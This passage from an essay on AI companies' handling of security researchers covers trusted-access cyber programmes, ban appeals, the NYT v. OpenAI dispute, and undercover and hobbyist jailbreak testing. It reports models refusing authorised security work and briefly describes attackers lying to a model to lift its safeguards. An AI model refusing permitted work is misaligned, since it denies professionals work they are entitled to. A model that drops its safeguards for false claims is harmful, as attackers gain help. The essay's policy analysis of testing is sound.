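A one-day pause on help with hacking would probably pass that test. A permanent ban on a researcher whose other projects depend on the account might not, especially if an attacker can open a new account in ten minutes. The company can therefore impose a brief, narrow restriction automatically and have a person decide whether to ban the account. If each review took 20 minutes, all 2,290 would take about 760 hours, and a large company has enough staff to do that.

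Appeals correct many, but not all, mistakes. Suppose the company bans everyone it flagged, all of them appeal, and its reviewers restore 95% of the innocent accounts and 10% of the attackers'. About 110 innocent users and 81 attackers would remain banned, so more than half of the remaining bans would be wrong. In practice, many innocent users would never appeal, and attackers would have false explanations ready. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. An appeal works much better if the company says, at least in general terms, which activity caused the ban, because the tester then knows whether to send her plan, the shop's permission or both.

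### Trusted access

AI companies' main answer to this problem is trusted access, which means loosening restrictions for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the ability to find and repair a vulnerability also helps someone exploit it. Anthropic's general models therefore block most cybersecurity work, and approved professionals get looser filters. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has had its current access levels since August 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*.

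| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Defense Access: malware analysis, incident response, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Daybreak Blue: similar work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| Higher level | Red Team Access: authorised attacks and exploit development | Daybreak Red: similar work, with fewer refusals on newer models and access to a specialised hacking model |
| Most restricted | Specialized Access: testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | GPT-6 Cyber, a model that needs separate approval |
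| Open to individual applicants | Lower level only | Lower level only |

According to the help page *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A company's in-house attack team must provide more, including proof of a security programme, evidence of its members' skills, and confirmation that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Testing firms can qualify through an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a listed vulnerability. Anthropic aims to decide on the lower level of access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed those reviews.

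OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, which makes approved accounts harder to steal. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI limits the programme to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and approved users still have to switch the looser filters on. The programme's lower level, Blue access, makes little difference on the newest models. With Blue access alone, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses as much as it does for ordinary users.

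These checks provide evidence that a detector lacks. A verified person has more to lose from misuse, and a company that bans her can recognise her if she returns. But checking someone's identity doesn't show what she intends, and the company usually has only her word that each test has permission. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. This makes sense because GTG-1002 might have been able to obtain a convincing company registration.

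Independent researchers have the most obvious complaint, since neither company accepts their applications for the higher level, however skilled they are. OpenAI says a few individuals may have access as exceptions, but nobody can apply for an exception. Anyone who tests under a pseudonym has to reveal their identity to the company, and people who can't afford a paid plan can't join at all.

Foreign researchers may face extra obstacles. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could compel it to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for its most restricted level with the US government, though it says it is working to admit more organisations abroad. These concerns are reasonable after GTG-1002, but an honest researcher can't resolve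 them by showing good intentions, because they are about her country's government.

Neither company has a published rule against critics. However, Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is hard to measure. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its programmes, and that people without connections might never hear back. That evidence came from informal conversations about older programmes, so it doesn't show that either company now favours people it knows. The companies could make the suspicion easier to test by publishing how many independent and foreign applicants they accept, and why they reject the others.

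OpenAI presents its approach as more open than Anthropic's. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, as saying the company shouldn't be the sole judge of who gets its tools. OpenAI had just opened its programme to vetted government bodies, including state and local ones, while Anthropic was still limiting its Mythos model to a small consortium. But OpenAI still reviews the applications itself. To share that decision, it could let universities or professional bodies approve their own researchers, as the 2024 safe harbour proposal suggested.

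Trusted access is also little help to someone studying the AI model itself. Both programmes are for people who use a model to test other systems, and members must still follow the usual usage policies. The garden-shop researcher wants to know what a stranger can get from the chatbot, and she couldn't measure that if the AI company relaxed its filters for her.

### Refusals of authorised security work

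Throughout the summer of 2026, security professionals complained that models refused work they were authorized to do. Matt Suiche, an experienced security researcher, told TechCrunch that he was moved to a weaker model just for asking Fable for secure code (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). He thought the filter was reacting to keywords. A researcher could test this by sending the same programming tasks with and without the word "secure" and comparing how often the filter intervenes. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it is still working to reduce false alarms for secure coding.

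In July SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, summarised further complaints from a TechCrunch investigation. Researchers said the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after a company had approved them. Some inconsistency is normal for a language model, but it is a serious nuisance for someone with a deadline. An employee at a maker of smartphone components said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task.

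Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained why testers need help with attacks as well as repairs. A suspected vulnerability may be unreachable in practice, or it may matter only in a rare configuration. Often the only way to find out is to try to exploit it, and the tester then has to repeat the attack to confirm that the repair works. If a model helps with everything except the exploit, the tester has to guess which problems are urgent.

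Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses its title as a term for the burden on defenders when safeguards meant for the general public block their work. It recommends that organisations monitor how often their models refuse. That is good advice, and the figures would be better evidence than the complaints, which come from people who noticed a refusal and were annoyed enough to mention it. An organisation could record how many authorised requests a model refused, how long the delays lasted and whether approval reduced them.

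Verification sometimes solves the problem quickly. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security blogger describes being blocked by Claude one morning and approved through Anthropic's programme that afternoon. Others have given up on the large providers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told TechCrunch that the restrictions push law-abiding professionals toward Chinese open-weight models such as GLM, which they can run without anyone's approval. Some prefer local models regardless of the restrictions. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that trades in exploits, said his colleagues use them to find and exploit vulnerabilities so that valuable findings stay in-house.

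The providers answer that the same working exploit lets an engineer check a repair and gives a criminal a ready-made attack. Anthropic says it wants to block ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use work. The risk of misuse is a good reason to restrict the most powerful models, even if criminals can download others, because the downloadable models are usually less capable. Refusing simple tasks that every rival model will do makes little sense, because it barely delays an attacker and sends honest users to models where no provider can see misuse.

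Even a well-run programme will make some errors. Both companies warn that approved users may still be refused, and OpenAI asks those users to send its support team the request's identifier and a short description of the task. A company that tracked these reports could learn which safeguards mostly stop its own approved users.

### The *New York Times* and the charge of hacking

Research is harder to tell from misuse when the tester is openly hostile to the company. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and claimed that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. According to OpenAI, the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug it was working to fix, and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its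 terms of use.

Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the *Times*, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence that they copied its work. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead, but he didn't decide whether the *Times* had hacked OpenAI's products or whether its methods were legitimate.

"Hacking" seems the wrong word for what OpenAI described. OpenAI did not accuse the *Times* of stealing a password or entering a restricted part of its systems, and the text the *Times* was trying to obtain was its own. Breaking the terms of use is a matter between the company and its customer. The number of attempts is relevant to how often an ordinary reader would get an article this way, not to whether the *Times* hacked anything. If the *Times* needed 10,000 tries for each example, the examples would prove that the model could reproduce the articles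 but would be weak evidence about everyday use.

The dispute also shows a weakness in the signs of good faith. On a strict reading, the *Times* fails two of the tests, because it didn't report the problem privately and wait for a fix, and it used the results against OpenAI in court. But collecting evidence for a lawsuit is a lawful purpose, and a company can't reasonably count criticism or litigation as misuse. "Harmful use" should mean harm to users, bystanders or the security of the system. If it included harm to the company's reputation or legal position, most research worth publishing would count as misuse.

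OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious of tens of thousands of strange requests, and its systems had almost no way to detect that a newspaper's lawyers were behind them. The *Times* also had good reasons not to identify itself, because OpenAI could have changed the product before the newspaper finished collecting evidence. A neutral third party could have held a sealed copy of the test plan and later confirmed what the *Times* had intended.

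### Journalists who pose as children

Journalists sometimes pose as children to find out how chatbots treat them. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors. Meta called the testing manufactured and unrepresentative of how people use its products, but it restricted such role-play for accounts registered to minors.

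A reporter who claims to be 13 gives a chatbot a reason to apply more protections, whereas the GTG-1002 spies lied about who they were to make the model drop them. If the chatbot behaves worse than it should toward a declared child, her deception didn't cause that failure. Lying would normally count against a tester, and a false age breaks most companies' terms, but she has no good alternative, since using a real child would be far worse.

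A reporter who pushes a chatbot for hours toward a sexual conversation learns that a determined teenager could have one, but not whether it happens to children who ask about homework. To answer Meta's objection more specifically, she should publish how many conversations she held, who raised the subject and how often the chatbot declined. The most useful comparison would be several conversations in which she poses as a child and never mentions sex.

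Undercover testing also needs stricter limits than most other testing. The reporter should use an adult's account, involve no real child's name or photograph, and end the conversation once the chatbot's response is clearly unacceptable. She should get legal advice first, because some countries' laws on child abuse material cover written text about fictional children. An editor should approve the deception in writing beforehand and agree that no open approach would answer the question. The AI company can't see any of this in its logs, and it may be right to suspend the account until the newspaper explains.

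### Hobbyists who test for sport

Some people jailbreak chatbots for the challenge and to impress their friends. They rarely have a plan, an employer or anyone's permission. They may not intend to improve security, so they could fall outside the legal definition of good faith even if they harm nobody.

People's conduct is a better guide than their motive for telling research from misuse. A hobbyist who makes a chatbot swear and tells his friends has done little beyond breaking the terms of use. If he unexpectedly gets instructions for a poison, what he does next matters much more. If he deletes the dangerous part and reports the jailbreak, he has done a tester's job without intending to. If he offers the jailbreak for sale to strangers, it no longer matters that he found it for fun.

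The company will usually have to respond before it knows which of these he will do. For minor cases, a warning with a link to its reporting channel seems better than a ban. A determined hobbyist could get around a ban in a few minutes, and it would give him a reason not to report the next jailbreak. The warning should specify what he must not do, such as ask for help with weapons or share a working method. If he continues after that, he can't claim he didn't know the rules, and the company has a better reason to close his account.
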